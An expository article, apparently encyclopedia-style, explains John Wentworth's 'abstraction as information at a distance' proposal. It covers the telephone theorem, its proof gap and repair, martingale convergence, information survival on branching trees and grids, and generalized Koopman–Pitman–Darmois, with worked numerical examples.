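# Abstraction as information at a distance: the telephone theorem, redundant information and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

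## The proposal and the probability theory it uses

Abstraction means replacing a detailed description with a smaller one that is still good for making predictions. Between 2020 and 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), developed a mathematical account of it in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, with several theorems in support. On this account, the concepts a mind finds useful are summaries of the information about a system that is still relevant far away from it. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) carefully proved two of the theorems, though they left some regularity conditions open in one of them. They thought the remaining arguments needed more work before they could be called theorems.

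A gear in a gearbox contains a vast number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer tracks one number, the rotation speed, and ignores nearly everything else. Why is the rotation speed a useful concept when the motion of one particular atom is not? Part of the answer is that an engineer can estimate the speed from any small patch of the gear, by averaging the velocities of the atoms in the patch and allowing for its distance from the axis, whereas distant patches don't help reconstruct the jiggling of a single atom. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, adds that, conversely, someone who already knows the rotation speed can predict the motion of many different patches.

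### The 2020 proposal and the hypothesis built on it

Wentworth first put the idea in terms of distance. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) one example is typing "4+3" into a computer: a few microns from the arithmetic circuit its exact voltages no longer matter, only the numbers that go in and come out. Another is an astronomer who predicts the sun's path and treats every other star as a point with a mass. To make this exact, take variables X₁, …, Xₙ and decide, for each Xᵢ, which of the others count as nearby. A function f(Xᵢ) is an adequate summary of Xᵢ when

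P(far variables | f(Xᵢ)) = P(far variables | Xᵢ),

so that someone who has only the summary predicts distant things exactly as well as someone who has all of Xᵢ. The nearby variables drop out by averaging. The same post has a second version for planning, in which any two ways of setting Xᵢ that share a summary must have the same effects far away. The theorems that followed concern prediction.

This definition does not require the summary to be small, since f(Xᵢ) = Xᵢ always satisfies it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world commonly admits small high-level summaries and that many different minds learn the same ones. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and expected the shared summaries to be the objects and categories that people already recognize. In a May 2022 interview on the AXRP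 podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that the mathematics did not yet address which minds the hypothesis covers.

### Information along chains and across networks

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Toss a fair coin and have somebody report the result. The coin starts with one bit of uncertainty. A perfect report removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and a report made without looking removes none. If the reporter is wrong one time in ten, the uncertainty that remains is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. In symbols,

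I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X), the entropy, is the uncertainty in X and H(X | Y) is what remains of it, on average, after learning Y.

Bits of this kind do not always add up across variables. Let X and Y be two independent fair coin flips, and let Z record whether they differ. Neither X nor Y alone carries any information about Z, but together they determine it.

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For example, suppose the first person in a line has a fair random bit X₀, and each person whispers the bit to the next, with a 10% chance of error each time. The fifth listener's bit depends on the first four listeners' bits only through the fourth's. The second listener is wrong 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), so their bit carries 0.32 bits of information about X₀. The third is wrong 24.4%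 of the time and has 0.20 bits. By the tenth, the error rate is 44.6% and less than a hundredth of a bit remains.

The decline is a general fact and does not depend on the numbers. For any Markov chain X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes two lines. Split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in both possible orders:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

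In a Markov chain, Z adds nothing about X for someone who knows Y, so the second term on the left is zero. The loss I(X; Y) − I(X; Z) therefore equals I(X; Y | Z), which is never negative because it is a mutual information. In the whispering line, the second step loses 0.53 − 0.32 = 0.21 bits. The loss is zero exactly when Y adds nothing about X for someone who already knows Z. This case matters most later on and is the starting point for the telephone theorem, Wentworth's result on what information survives along an endless chain.

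A Bayes net can represent the branching in physical systems, which a chain cannot. It is a diagram of arrows with no loops, in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete state is then the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Suppose A is a fair bit and two people, B and C, copy it independently with a 10% error rate. The probability that A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 120 numbers, while a full table of their joint distribution needs over a billion. Wentworth pictures the low-level physics of the universe as one huge Bayes net, in which things interact directly only with what is next to them in space and time.

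A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. In the whispering line, the second and fourth listeners form a blanket around the third. If both heard a 1, the probability that the third also heard a 1 is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. Learning what the first and fifth heard as well doesn't change this probability. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gives the physical example of a box that someone closes and later opens. Its contents interact with the rest of the world only through the walls and through the state of the box at those two moments.

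Wentworth also uses blankets to define "far away". In the AXRP interview he describes nested spheres of spacetime around a point, each a blanket that separates what is inside it from what is outside. Information from the middle has to cross every sphere in turn, so the spheres form a Markov chain. "Far away" means the limit as the number of spheres crossed grows. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the spheres can be close together or far apart, so the definition can't distinguish three units of distance from ten. Wentworth agreed but said the theorem is only about the limit.

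The abstraction also depends on the choice of blankets. Filan imagined a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another broadcasting the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth answered that blankets drawn outwards along different directions may give different abstractions. So on this definition a system can have a separate summary for each way of moving away from it, rather than one for all purposes.

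### Summaries that lose nothing

The proposal also uses sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, another LessWrong post, traces the idea to the statistician R. A. Fisher around 1920. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand, and ten tosses give seven heads. Any particular sequence with seven heads has probability 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 if the coin is fair and 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.00168 if it is biased. The probability that the coin is biased is therefore 63%, whatever order the heads came in. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for whether the coin is fair, even though it has only eleven possible values and there are 1,024 possible sequences.

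The saving can grow with the amount of data. Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) gives the example of samples from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with unknown mean and variance. The sample mean and variance are sufficient, so the summary is two numbers long however many samples there are.

Any one problem has many sufficient statistics (the complete data set is always one of them), and Wentworth needed the smallest. The smallest is the posterior, the probability distribution of the target given the data. *The Telephone Theorem* uses this fact, a lemma of what Wentworth calls the Minimal Map Theorem, and the later arguments use it repeatedly. Let x be the data, q a value of the target, and F(x) the whole distribution P(q | x) as a function of q. We will call F the posterior summary. The proof must show that F is sufficient and that no sufficient statistic is smaller.

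The first is that F is sufficient. Suppose the data are gone and only the value of the summary remains, F(x) = φ, where φ is some distribution over the target. The probability of q is now an average of P(q | x) over all the data sets that could have produced φ. But every one of those data sets has P(q | x) = φ(q), by the definition of F, and an average of equal numbers is that number. So

P(q | F(x) = φ) = φ(q),

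which is the probability that someone with the full data would have assigned. A forecaster who works out a 63% chance, loses the notes and remembers only the 63% should still believe 63%.

The second is that F is the smallest sufficient statistic. Let G be any other sufficient statistic. Sufficiency means that P(q | x) = P(q | G(x)) for every q. The left-hand side is F(x), and the right-hand side depends on x only through G(x), so F(x) can be computed from G(x) alone. F therefore never separates two data sets that G maps to the same value, and its entropy is never higher than G's.

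To see the difference, suppose the coin in the example is either fair or loaded, and the only question is which. A loaded coin has either an 80% chance of heads or an 80% chance of tails, and the two kinds are equally likely. The count of heads is still sufficient, but it is no longer the smallest summary, because seven heads and three heads are equally good evidence of loading. If fair and loaded were equally likely to begin with, either count gives a 46% posterior probability that the coin is loaded. Across all eleven counts the posterior takes six values, one for each possible distance from an even split.

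The posterior depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, but the choice of prior mostly doesn't affect which data sets the smallest summary distinguishes. Two data sets with equal posteriors under one prior have equal posteriors under any other, provided both priors leave every value of the target possible. The choice of target does affect the summary, as the loaded coin shows. "Smallest" here means only that the summary draws the fewest distinctions among data sets. A posterior over a complicated target can still be very long to write down and hard to compute.

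Exponential families are the distributions for which a large object of this kind becomes a short list of numbers. In an exponential family the data and the parameters interact only through a product of fixed-length feature vectors in the exponent:

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(u(θ) · f(x)) / Z(θ).

Here f(x) is a list of features of the data, u(θ) is a list of the same length computed from the parameters, h(x) does not involve the parameters, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, a single toss of a coin with an 80% chance of heads has this form, with x equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The feature is x itself, u is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, and Z is 1 + e^1.386 = 5, which gives heads a probability of 4/5. For ten tosses the exponents add, so the single feature becomes the number of heads, which is the sufficient statistic from before.

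In the 1930s Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently found that, under some regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose length stays fixed as the number of independent samples from the same distribution grows. Wentworth's generalized theorem (gKPD) extends this result to systems whose variables influence one another.

### What the theorems were for

Wentworth wanted these results partly for an experiment. In April 2021, the plan was to simulate a reasonably realistic system, compute summaries of the information about each part that is still relevant far away, train models on the same system, and check whether the models had learned those summaries. Wentworth called the final goal an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard form.

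The 2020 definition does not supply such an algorithm. By the lemma, the best summary of a layer of variables for predicting something distant is a posterior distribution. The obvious way to find it is to tabulate one posterior for each state of the layer. But a layer of 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and every added variable doubles the table. Some systems, such as the whispering line, have shortcuts that make them easy to solve by hand, but a simulated gearbox or a box of gas has none so simple.

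*The Telephone Theorem* presents its result as a way around the problem. If only certain exact relations between neighbouring layers can carry information a long way, a program can search for those relations locally without computing the long-range distribution. According to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a companion to the 2023 formalization, Wentworth had a related goal for gKPD, which was to show that exponential families describe natural abstractions. A program could then store each abstraction as a short list of features.

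### Chronology

The dates come from the posts themselves, from links between them and from an index page, LessWrong's *Abstraction*.

- 19 March 2020: *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* proposes that an abstraction is the information relevant far away.
- 15 July 2021: Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* states and proves gKPD.
- Between 15 July and 20 September 2021: *The Telephone Theorem* appears, citing gKPD; a project update of 20 September links to it.
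- 13 February 2022: *Abstractions as Redundant Information* redefines abstractions by what survives resampling, the repeated redrawing of one variable given all the others.
- 18 May 2022: *Maxent and Abstractions* collects the maximum-entropy arguments for connecting gKPD to abstractions.
- 20 December 2022: *The "Minimal Latents" Approach to Natural Abstractions* turns to the smallest hidden variable that makes the parts of a system independent.
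- 16 March 2023: Chan, Lang and Jenner publish their formalization and critique.
- 27 December 2023: *Natural Latents: The Math* introduces natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, develop in a paper of 4 September 2025.

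## The telephone theorem and its proof

The telephone theorem is named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth applies the game to estimating a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the original message, M₀, and Mₙ is the state of all the molecules in the nth shell of air around the toaster. Successive shells are nested Markov blankets, like the spheres of spacetime in the AXRP interview, so M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … is a Markov chain.

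Air can change the form of a message without losing any of it. If each shell of air is cooler than the last by a predictable amount, someone with a distant thermometer can correct for the difference. Only small random air currents reduce the mutual information, because nobody can correct for them.

The layers can also be successive moments in time. For a sealed box of gas, let Mₙ be the state of every molecule at the nth moment. Chaotic collisions quickly amplify quantum uncertainty, so most facts about the starting state soon become unrecoverable. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and physicists use these same quantities to describe a gas. Wentworth wanted a result that would explain this match and hold for distance in space as well as time.

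### Wentworth's argument

By the data processing inequality, I(M₀; Mₙ) never increases as n grows. Mutual information is also never negative, so if it starts out finite, it converges to a limit, which may be zero. Once it is close to that limit, every later step must conserve it except for a small loss.

If a chain starts with 20 bits, at most 200 steps can each lose a tenth of a bit or more, because 200 such losses would use up all 20 bits. The proof doesn't determine where in the chain those steps fall. They could all come at the beginning, or they could come after a million perfect copies.

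Wentworth's slogan, that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost, is roughly right for the late steps but not for the chain as a whole. Suppose the first listener mishears a random bit 10% of the time and everyone afterwards repeats exactly what they hear. Then 0.53 of the original 1 bit of information survives, however long the chain is. Wentworth allows for such cases, noting that partial uncertainty can enter early on.

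According to Wentworth, a step conserves information perfectly only if a deterministic constraint carries that information. This means that some quantity can be computed from either of two neighbouring messages, and the two results are always equal. In the game, for example, information about the length of the original message survives perfectly only if every player's message is exactly as long as the one before.

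Stated exactly, M₁ and M₂ contain the same amount of information about M₀ if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f₁(M₁) = f₂(M₂) with probability 1,

P(M₀ | M₁) = P(M₀ | f₁(M₁)) and P(M₀ | M₂) = P(M₀ | f₂(M₂)).

The equality between f₁ and f₂ is the deterministic constraint. Two functions that always output zero would satisfy it, but the other equations rule them out by requiring both functions to be sufficient statistics for M₀.

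Wentworth's appendix proves the claim by writing the joint distribution in two ways. In the chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂, someone who knows M₁ learns nothing more about M₀ from M₂, so

P(M₀, M₁, M₂) = P(M₀ | M₁) · P(M₁, M₂).

If the step from M₁ to M₂ loses no information, then someone who knows M₂ also learns nothing more about M₀ from M₁. This is the zero-loss case of the data processing inequality, and it gives

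P(M₀, M₁, M₂) = P(M₀ | M₂) · P(M₁, M₂).

Equating the two right-hand sides and cancelling P(M₁, M₂) leaves

P(M₀ | M₁ = m₁) = P(M₀ | M₂ = m₂)

for every pair of messages m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. Now let fₖ(m) be the posterior summary P(M₀ | Mₖ = m). The last equation then becomes f₁(M₁) = f₂(M₂), and the posterior summary is always sufficient.

The converse takes one line. If the two functions exist, then for any m₁ and m₂ that can occur together,

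P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | f₁(m₁)) = P(M₀ | f₂(m₂)) = P(M₀ | m₂).

Equal posteriors mean that M₁ adds no information about M₀ once M₂ is known, so the step from M₁ to M₂ loses no information about M₀. Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works through both directions for variables with finitely many possible values. The functions are unique only up to relabelling, just as a constraint on a temperature is the same whether it is written in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

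### One copied bit and one noisy bit

Let M₀ consist of two independent fair bits. Each step copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1, as in the whispering line. After n steps, the second bit matches its original value with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit matches its original value | Information about the noisy bit | Total information about M₀ |
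|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 bits | 1.531 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.320 bits | 1.320 bits |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.079 bits | 1.079 bits |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 bits | 1.008 bits |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 bits | 1.0001 bits |

The total approaches 1 bit. Someone who receives the twentieth message knows the copied bit and can do little better than guess the noisy bit's original value. At any finite n, the posterior summary still takes four values, one for each state of the message. As n grows, these values converge in pairs, and in the limit the summary depends only on the copied bit.

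The noisy bit fades as a classic theorem on Markov chains predicts. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013), a paper about what the present can reveal about the evolutionary past, gives the theorem's conditions. The transition probabilities must be constant, every state must eventually be able to lead to every other, and the chain must not be locked into a fixed cycle. Information about the past then falls to zero exponentially fast. The noisy bit meets these conditions, and in the long run it loses about 36% of its remaining information at each step. The copied bit does not meet them, because a 0 can never become a 1.

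### The gap in the original proof

The total in the table falls at every step and never reaches 1 bit. Wentworth's lemma about exact conservation covers only steps that lose no information, so it does not apply to any step of this chain. A reader's comment under *The Telephone Theorem* pointed out that the proof in effect assumes the information stops falling at some point, but it may keep falling forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

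The gap matters in chains where the part of the information that keeps falling has a limit above zero, rather than tending to zero as in the two-bit chain. For example, a chain may carry a single bit whose chance of flipping shrinks from 0.1 at the first step to 0.01 at the second, 0.001 at the third and so on. About 0.50 bits of information about the original value survive forever. Yet any two neighbours have some chance of disagreeing, so a search for informative quantities that neighbouring messages always share would find none, and the lemma does not explain how this half bit survives.

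### The repaired theorem

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner replaced the claim that neighbouring summaries become equal with the claim that the summaries converge. Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or absolutely continuous (have a probability density). Then there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that each fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic of Mₙ for predicting M₀, and the sequence fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞. The posterior P(M₀ | Mₙ) can be used as fₙ(Mₙ).

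Convergence in probability means that, for any positive margin, the chance that the nth summary differs from the limit by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows. Two neighbouring summaries need never be exactly equal.

Chan wrote the formal proof, and the three authors also published a sketch of it. The sketch starts from the fact that the information converges. For any small ε there is therefore a point in the chain after which less than ε remains to be lost. For every message Mₜ after that point, and every later message Mₜ₊ₖ,

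I(M₀; Mₜ) − I(M₀; Mₜ₊ₖ) = I(M₀; Mₜ | Mₜ₊ₖ) < ε.

It matters that this holds for every k and not only for neighbours, because a sequence can take smaller and smaller steps and still never settle, as the sums 1, 1 + ½, 1 + ½ + ⅓, … show. Here the bound applies across any number of later steps, so the summaries cannot keep drifting.

The rest of the proof repeats the cancellation from Wentworth's lemma with approximate equalities. If the conditional mutual information is tiny, M₀ and Mₜ are nearly independent given Mₜ₊ₖ. Chan, Lang and Jenner write the joint distribution of M₀ and Mₜ given Mₜ₊ₖ in two ways, divide out the common factor and get P(M₀ | Mₜ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₜ₊ₖ).

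A slightly different route makes the size of the error explicit. The loss of information between the two messages is exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure, written D, of how much one distribution differs from another) between their posteriors:

I(M₀; Mₜ | Mₜ₊ₖ) = E[ D( P(M₀ | Mₜ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₜ₊ₖ) ) ].

A standard inequality turns this into a bound on probabilities. On average, the two posteriors differ by at most √(0.35ε), with ε in bits, in the probability they give to the event on which they disagree most. If 0.01 bits remain to be lost, the average gap is under 6 percentage points. In the two-bit chain, about 0.0083 bits remain to be lost after ten steps, so the bound is 5.4 percentage points. The true gap from the limit is also 5.4 points, since the posterior for the noisy bit is 55.4% against an eventual 50%.

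This proof subtracts one amount of information from another, which requires both to be finite. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) show that a variable that is not discrete has infinite mutual information with itself. If M₀ is the exact length of a piece of string and every message repeats it to infinitely many decimal places, the information is infinite at every step and the subtraction is undefined. Wentworth's argument explicitly assumes that the information is finite at the start, but the sketch in *Natural Abstractions* does not address this.

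### A shorter proof from martingale theory

A classical theorem of probability gives a stronger result in fewer steps and without the finiteness condition. For a possible value x of a discrete M₀, let pₙ = P(M₀ = x | Mₙ). Given Mₙ, later messages add no information about M₀, so pₙ is also the probability that M₀ = x given the entire chain from Mₙ onwards.

Now suppose that another listener missed Mₙ but heard everything after it. This listener's probability is pₙ₊₁, by the same reasoning. It must also be the average of pₙ over what Mₙ might have been, given the later messages:

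E[ pₙ | Mₙ₊₁, Mₙ₊₂, … ] = pₙ₊₁.

A sequence with this property is called a reverse martingale, or backwards martingale. An ordinary martingale describes, for example, the probabilities a forecaster assigns as new evidence arrives, whereas in a reverse martingale the evidence shrinks with every step.

Lévy's downward theorem implies that such a sequence always converges. In the version in Androma's *Backwards Martingale Convergence Theorem*, the convergence is almost sure, and the limit is the conditional expectation given the tail. For the telephone theorem this means

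P(M₀ = x | Mₙ) → P(M₀ = x | tail) with probability 1.

The tail is the information one can still extract from the chain after discarding any finite number of messages from its beginning. In the two-bit chain, the tail contains the copied bit but no information about the noisy bit's original value.

If the probabilities did not converge, they would have to cross some interval infinitely often, for example by repeatedly falling from above 60% to below 40%. The lecture notes *Martingales in discrete time* rule this out by reading the sequence backwards, which turns it into an ordinary martingale, and counting the crossings. For a probability, the usual bound allows at most two falls from above 60% to below 40% on average, however long the chain is.

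The classical theorem improves on the repaired theorem in two ways. First, it gives almost-sure convergence, so with probability 1 the posterior in a run of the chain eventually stays near its limit. The repaired theorem gives only convergence in probability, which allows a run to have occasional large departures from the limit forever, provided they become rare enough. Second, the classical theorem identifies the limit as the posterior given the tail, while the proof of the repaired theorem shows only that a limit exists.

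Finding out what the tail contains can still take a lot of work. Zhou (2023), in lecture notes on the martingale theorem, uses it to prove the law of large numbers, the result that the average of many independent draws approaches the true mean. The theorem shows that the averages converge. To show that their limit is a constant, and therefore the mean, Zhou needs Kolmogorov's zero–one law, a separate fact about the tail of a sequence of independent draws. No such fact is available for Markov chains in general, and the tail of a physical system has to be worked out case by case.

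### The charge of tautology

Wentworth called the theorem "a ridiculously powerful mathematical tool". The reader who pointed out the gap thought the mathematics "pretty tautological", but granted that the proof was not trivial. In that reader's summary, *The Telephone Theorem* claims that predicting M₀ from Mₙ requires keeping only the posterior P(M₀ | Mₙ), and that these posteriors eventually stop changing because a chain can't keep losing information for ever.

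The claim about keeping the posterior is standard. Minimal sufficient statistics appear in course material such as Xie's information theory lectures.

The claim about convergence is less trivial than the charge suggests, because a constant amount of information does not by itself make the posterior converge. Suppose that M₀ is again a pair of fair bits, and that odd-numbered messages reveal the first bit and even-numbered messages reveal the second. Each message carries exactly 1 bit about M₀, but the posterior switches back and forth forever. This sequence is not a Markov chain, because a bit that is missing from one message returns in the next. In a Markov chain, lost information cannot return, so a stable amount of information forces the posterior to settle.

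The Markov property also restricts how one can draw the layers. For example, a player who didn't catch the message can ask an earlier player to repeat it a week later. The whispers alone are then no longer a Markov chain, so each layer also has to include the earlier players' memories. Those memories hold the information that seemed to disappear from the whispers and return.

I think the charge is fairer as a complaint that the theorem implies little about the limit. Other results on chains are much more definite. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) shows that a message passed through a line of relays with noise between them is eventually lost, however each relay processes what it receives, as long as the average signal satisfies a constraint. That result depends on specific assumptions about the noise. The telephone theorem makes no such assumptions, so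 it allows all of the information, none of it or any amount in between to survive, and it puts no bound on the size of the surviving summary.

The theorem also gives less help in finding the summary than Wentworth's presentation suggests. The reader took Wentworth to be looking for quantities such as the pressure of a gas, an average of measurements or the length of a message, and saw no general way to find them. A program can check whether f₁(M₁) = f₂(M₂) by looking only at neighbouring layers. But checking that these functions carry all the information about M₀ requires going back to M₀, however far away it is. A local search can therefore find a quantity that survives without showing that nothing else does, and it misses the half bit in the chain with shrinking flip probabilities.

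The same comment raised a problem of direction. In Wentworth's 2020 definition, an abstraction is a summary of something nearby that is good enough for predicting distant things. The theorem instead keeps the nearby thing, M₀, as the target and summarizes layers further and further away from it. For a single chain, this is easy to fix by making the tail the target. The smallest sufficient statistic of M₀ for predicting the tail is then the summary required by the 2020 definition. In the two-bit chain, that summary is the copied bit. But distant things lie in many directions, and a summary good enough for predicting all of them at once might have to keep nearly everything about M₀.

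The theorem describes a limit at infinite distance and gives no rate of convergence, but real abstractions are useful at finite distances. Wentworth accepted this in *Brief responses to the critiques*, a reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, and used it to partly defend the informal proofs. Wentworth wrote that finite approximations were clearly the right setting, but the best way to handle them was not yet known, so it made sense to keep to sketches that might carry over to them. One of the three critics answered that most of the work would lie in turning the ideas into non-trivial statements about finite systems.

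Wentworth did have one finite variant, described in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that does not need a Markov chain. It starts with n variables and a target Y, and removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed the entropy H(Y), so at some stage removing any single remaining variable would lose at most H(Y)/n. With 1,000 variables and a one-bit target, that is at most a thousandth of a bit. The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions occur at these plateaus. The proposition does not establish this, since by that stage the remaining variables may carry no information about Y.

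## Constraints that hold only in the limit

*The Telephone Theorem*, in a section headed "The Big Loophole", allows for constraints that are never exact between neighbouring layers but become exact in the limit. In Wentworth's own example, the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) is zero at every step, yet information survives, so becoming exact in the limit cannot mean that this probability tends to one as n grows.

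### Copies of a string

Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, and so on, so that the nth layer contains 2ⁿ strings. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The average length in a layer is a sufficient statistic for the original length, because the errors are normal and all the strings in a layer have the same kind of ancestry. Generation k contributes 2ᵏ errors, each inherited by an equal share of the later strings, so together they add σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average. Over n generations the variance comes to

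σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ.

Layer n therefore gives as much information about the original string as a single measurement of it with an error of σ√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ). The error is 0.71σ for the first layer and 0.87σ for the second, and it approaches σ as n increases. If each string had only one copy, the error would be σ√n, which grows without limit.

Suppose that σ is 1 mm and the original lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The first layer then carries 3.83 bits about the original length, and even extremely distant layers carry 3.33 bits. A single line of copies has 0.5 bits left after 100 steps and eventually loses all information about the original length.

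Yet no informative quantity stays exactly the same from one layer to the next. The average shifts by about 0.02 mm between layers 10 and 11, and by less than 0.001 mm between layers 20 and 21. These shifts are normally distributed, so the probability that one is exactly zero is zero, and neighbouring averages never agree exactly. Any set of lengths in one layer can lead to any set in the next, so a function of the lengths that always had the same value in both layers would have to be constant, and so carry no information.

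### What has to converge

In the repaired theorem, "deterministic in the limit" means that the summaries fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability to a limit f∞. The string averages meet this condition because the gap between layer n's average and its eventual value has a standard deviation of σ/√2ⁿ, which is about 3% of σ after ten layers.

It is not enough for neighbouring layers to agree better and better. Wentworth wrote that the loophole works as long as the approximation improves at each step and converges to perfect determinism, but this condition is too weak. Take a chain that carries one fair bit and flips it with probability 1/(n+2) at step n. Neighbours agree 92% of the time at step 10 and 99% of the time at step 100, and the probability of agreement tends to one. The correlation with the original bit (the chance of matching it minus the chance of not matching it) is

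(1 − 2/3)(1 − 2/4) ⋯ (1 − 2/(n+2)) = 2/((n+1)(n+2)).

After ten steps this is 0.015, and it tends to zero. The flips become rarer but never stop, so all the information is lost in the limit. A probability of exact agreement that tends to one is therefore neither necessary (as the strings show) nor sufficient for information to survive.

### Bits on a branching tree

Mathematicians had already studied the string example with bits in place of lengths. A fair bit starts at the root of a tree, every vertex passes its bit to two children, and each link flips the bit with probability ε. Information about the root survives to arbitrarily distant layers exactly when

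2(1 − 2ε)² > 1,

which requires ε to be below about 0.146. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved this for regular trees in 1995, including the borderline case, where the information disappears. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, extended the threshold to infinite trees in general. Their version replaces the 2 with the tree's branching number, a kind of average number of children, though this number does not always settle the borderline case.

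The threshold comes from a race between signal and noise. Count the vertices in layer n that match the root and subtract those that don't. The expected lead is (2(1 − 2ε))ⁿ, while random fluctuations grow at least as fast as √2ⁿ. Layer 20, with just over a million vertices, shows the difference:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − 2ε)² | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Expected lead of the root's value | 12,089 | 38 |
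| Standard deviation of the lead | 13,659 | 1,547 |

With ε = 0.1, the lead stays comparable to the fluctuations at every depth. A lower bound by Evans and colleagues implies that the best guess from any layer, however distant, is right at least 72% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the fluctuations far exceed the lead in distant layers.

That alone doesn't rule out a cleverer use of the layer, so Evans and colleagues also needed an upper bound. They compared the tree with one in which the paths to different vertices share no links, and showed that the layer carries at most the sum of the information its vertices carry separately. Each vertex carries at most (1 − 2ε)²ⁿ bits, so the layer carries at most (2(1 − 2ε)²)ⁿ. For ε = 0.2 and n = 20, the layer's million bits carry at most 0.0014 bits about the root.

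The tree also complicates a claim that *Natural Abstractions* attributes to Wentworth, that redundantly represented information must have travelled almost deterministically. At ε = 0.1, each link in the tree is as noisy as a step in the whispering line, where almost nothing was left after ten steps. Only whole layers pass the information on faithfully.

The strings have no such threshold, and some information survives however large σ is. Flipping weakens the signal, since a child's bit has a correlation of only 1 − 2ε with its parent's, but a cutting error leaves the expected length unchanged. The lengths can also spread out indefinitely, though information can survive without this. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* shows that on a tree with Gaussian noise and a cap on the average strength of the signal, suitable relays can keep a bit recoverable at any noise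 level.

### Layers that grow more slowly

Information can persist over distance more easily in these trees because each layer is twice the size of the one before. The shells of air around Wentworth's toaster grow only with the square of the distance, and air from different parts of one shell mixes in the next.

Networks in which each vertex combines several inputs can preserve a bit with far smaller layers. *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) showed that layers growing slightly faster than the logarithm of their distance from the source are enough if the noise is low. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) found the critical noise level for random networks in which each vertex takes a majority vote of three or more inputs. The votes correct errors before they accumulate.

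Whether the bit survives depends on both the geometry and the local rule. Makur and colleagues proved that on a two-dimensional grid, the bit disappears at any noise level if every vertex applies AND to its inputs or every vertex applies XOR. Polyanskiy (2020), in *Information and inference on trees*, conjectured that no rule preserves the bit in two dimensions, but that some rule does in three or more dimensions when the noise is low enough.

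*Gaussian Broadcast on Grids* (Jiradilok and Mossel, 2024) studies the closest grid version of the string example, in which each vertex passes on a weighted combination of its inputs plus normal noise. Its finite models have subcritical and supercritical regimes, and at the critical point the correlation with the source vanishes in every dimension. The telephone theorem is compatible with all of these outcomes, so determining whether a toaster's temperature leaves a permanent trace in the surrounding air requires a model of the air.

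### Does the survivor have to be an average?

Wentworth suspected that constraints that appear only in the limit always involve an average of independent noise terms, as in the string example. In a September 2021 project update, Wentworth listed this as an open question and expected infinite averages to be the only possibility besides exact constraints. If so, the next task in the research plan would be to work out which quantities to average.

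A single chain is enough to refute the guess as stated. Let the chain carry one fair bit and flip it with probability 1/(n+1)² at step n, so that the first flip probabilities are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The correlation with the original bit is 0.5 after one step, 0.389 after two and 0.258 after ten. Its limit is

(1 − 2/4)(1 − 2/9)(1 − 2/16) ⋯ = −sin(π√2)/(π√2) ≈ 0.217.

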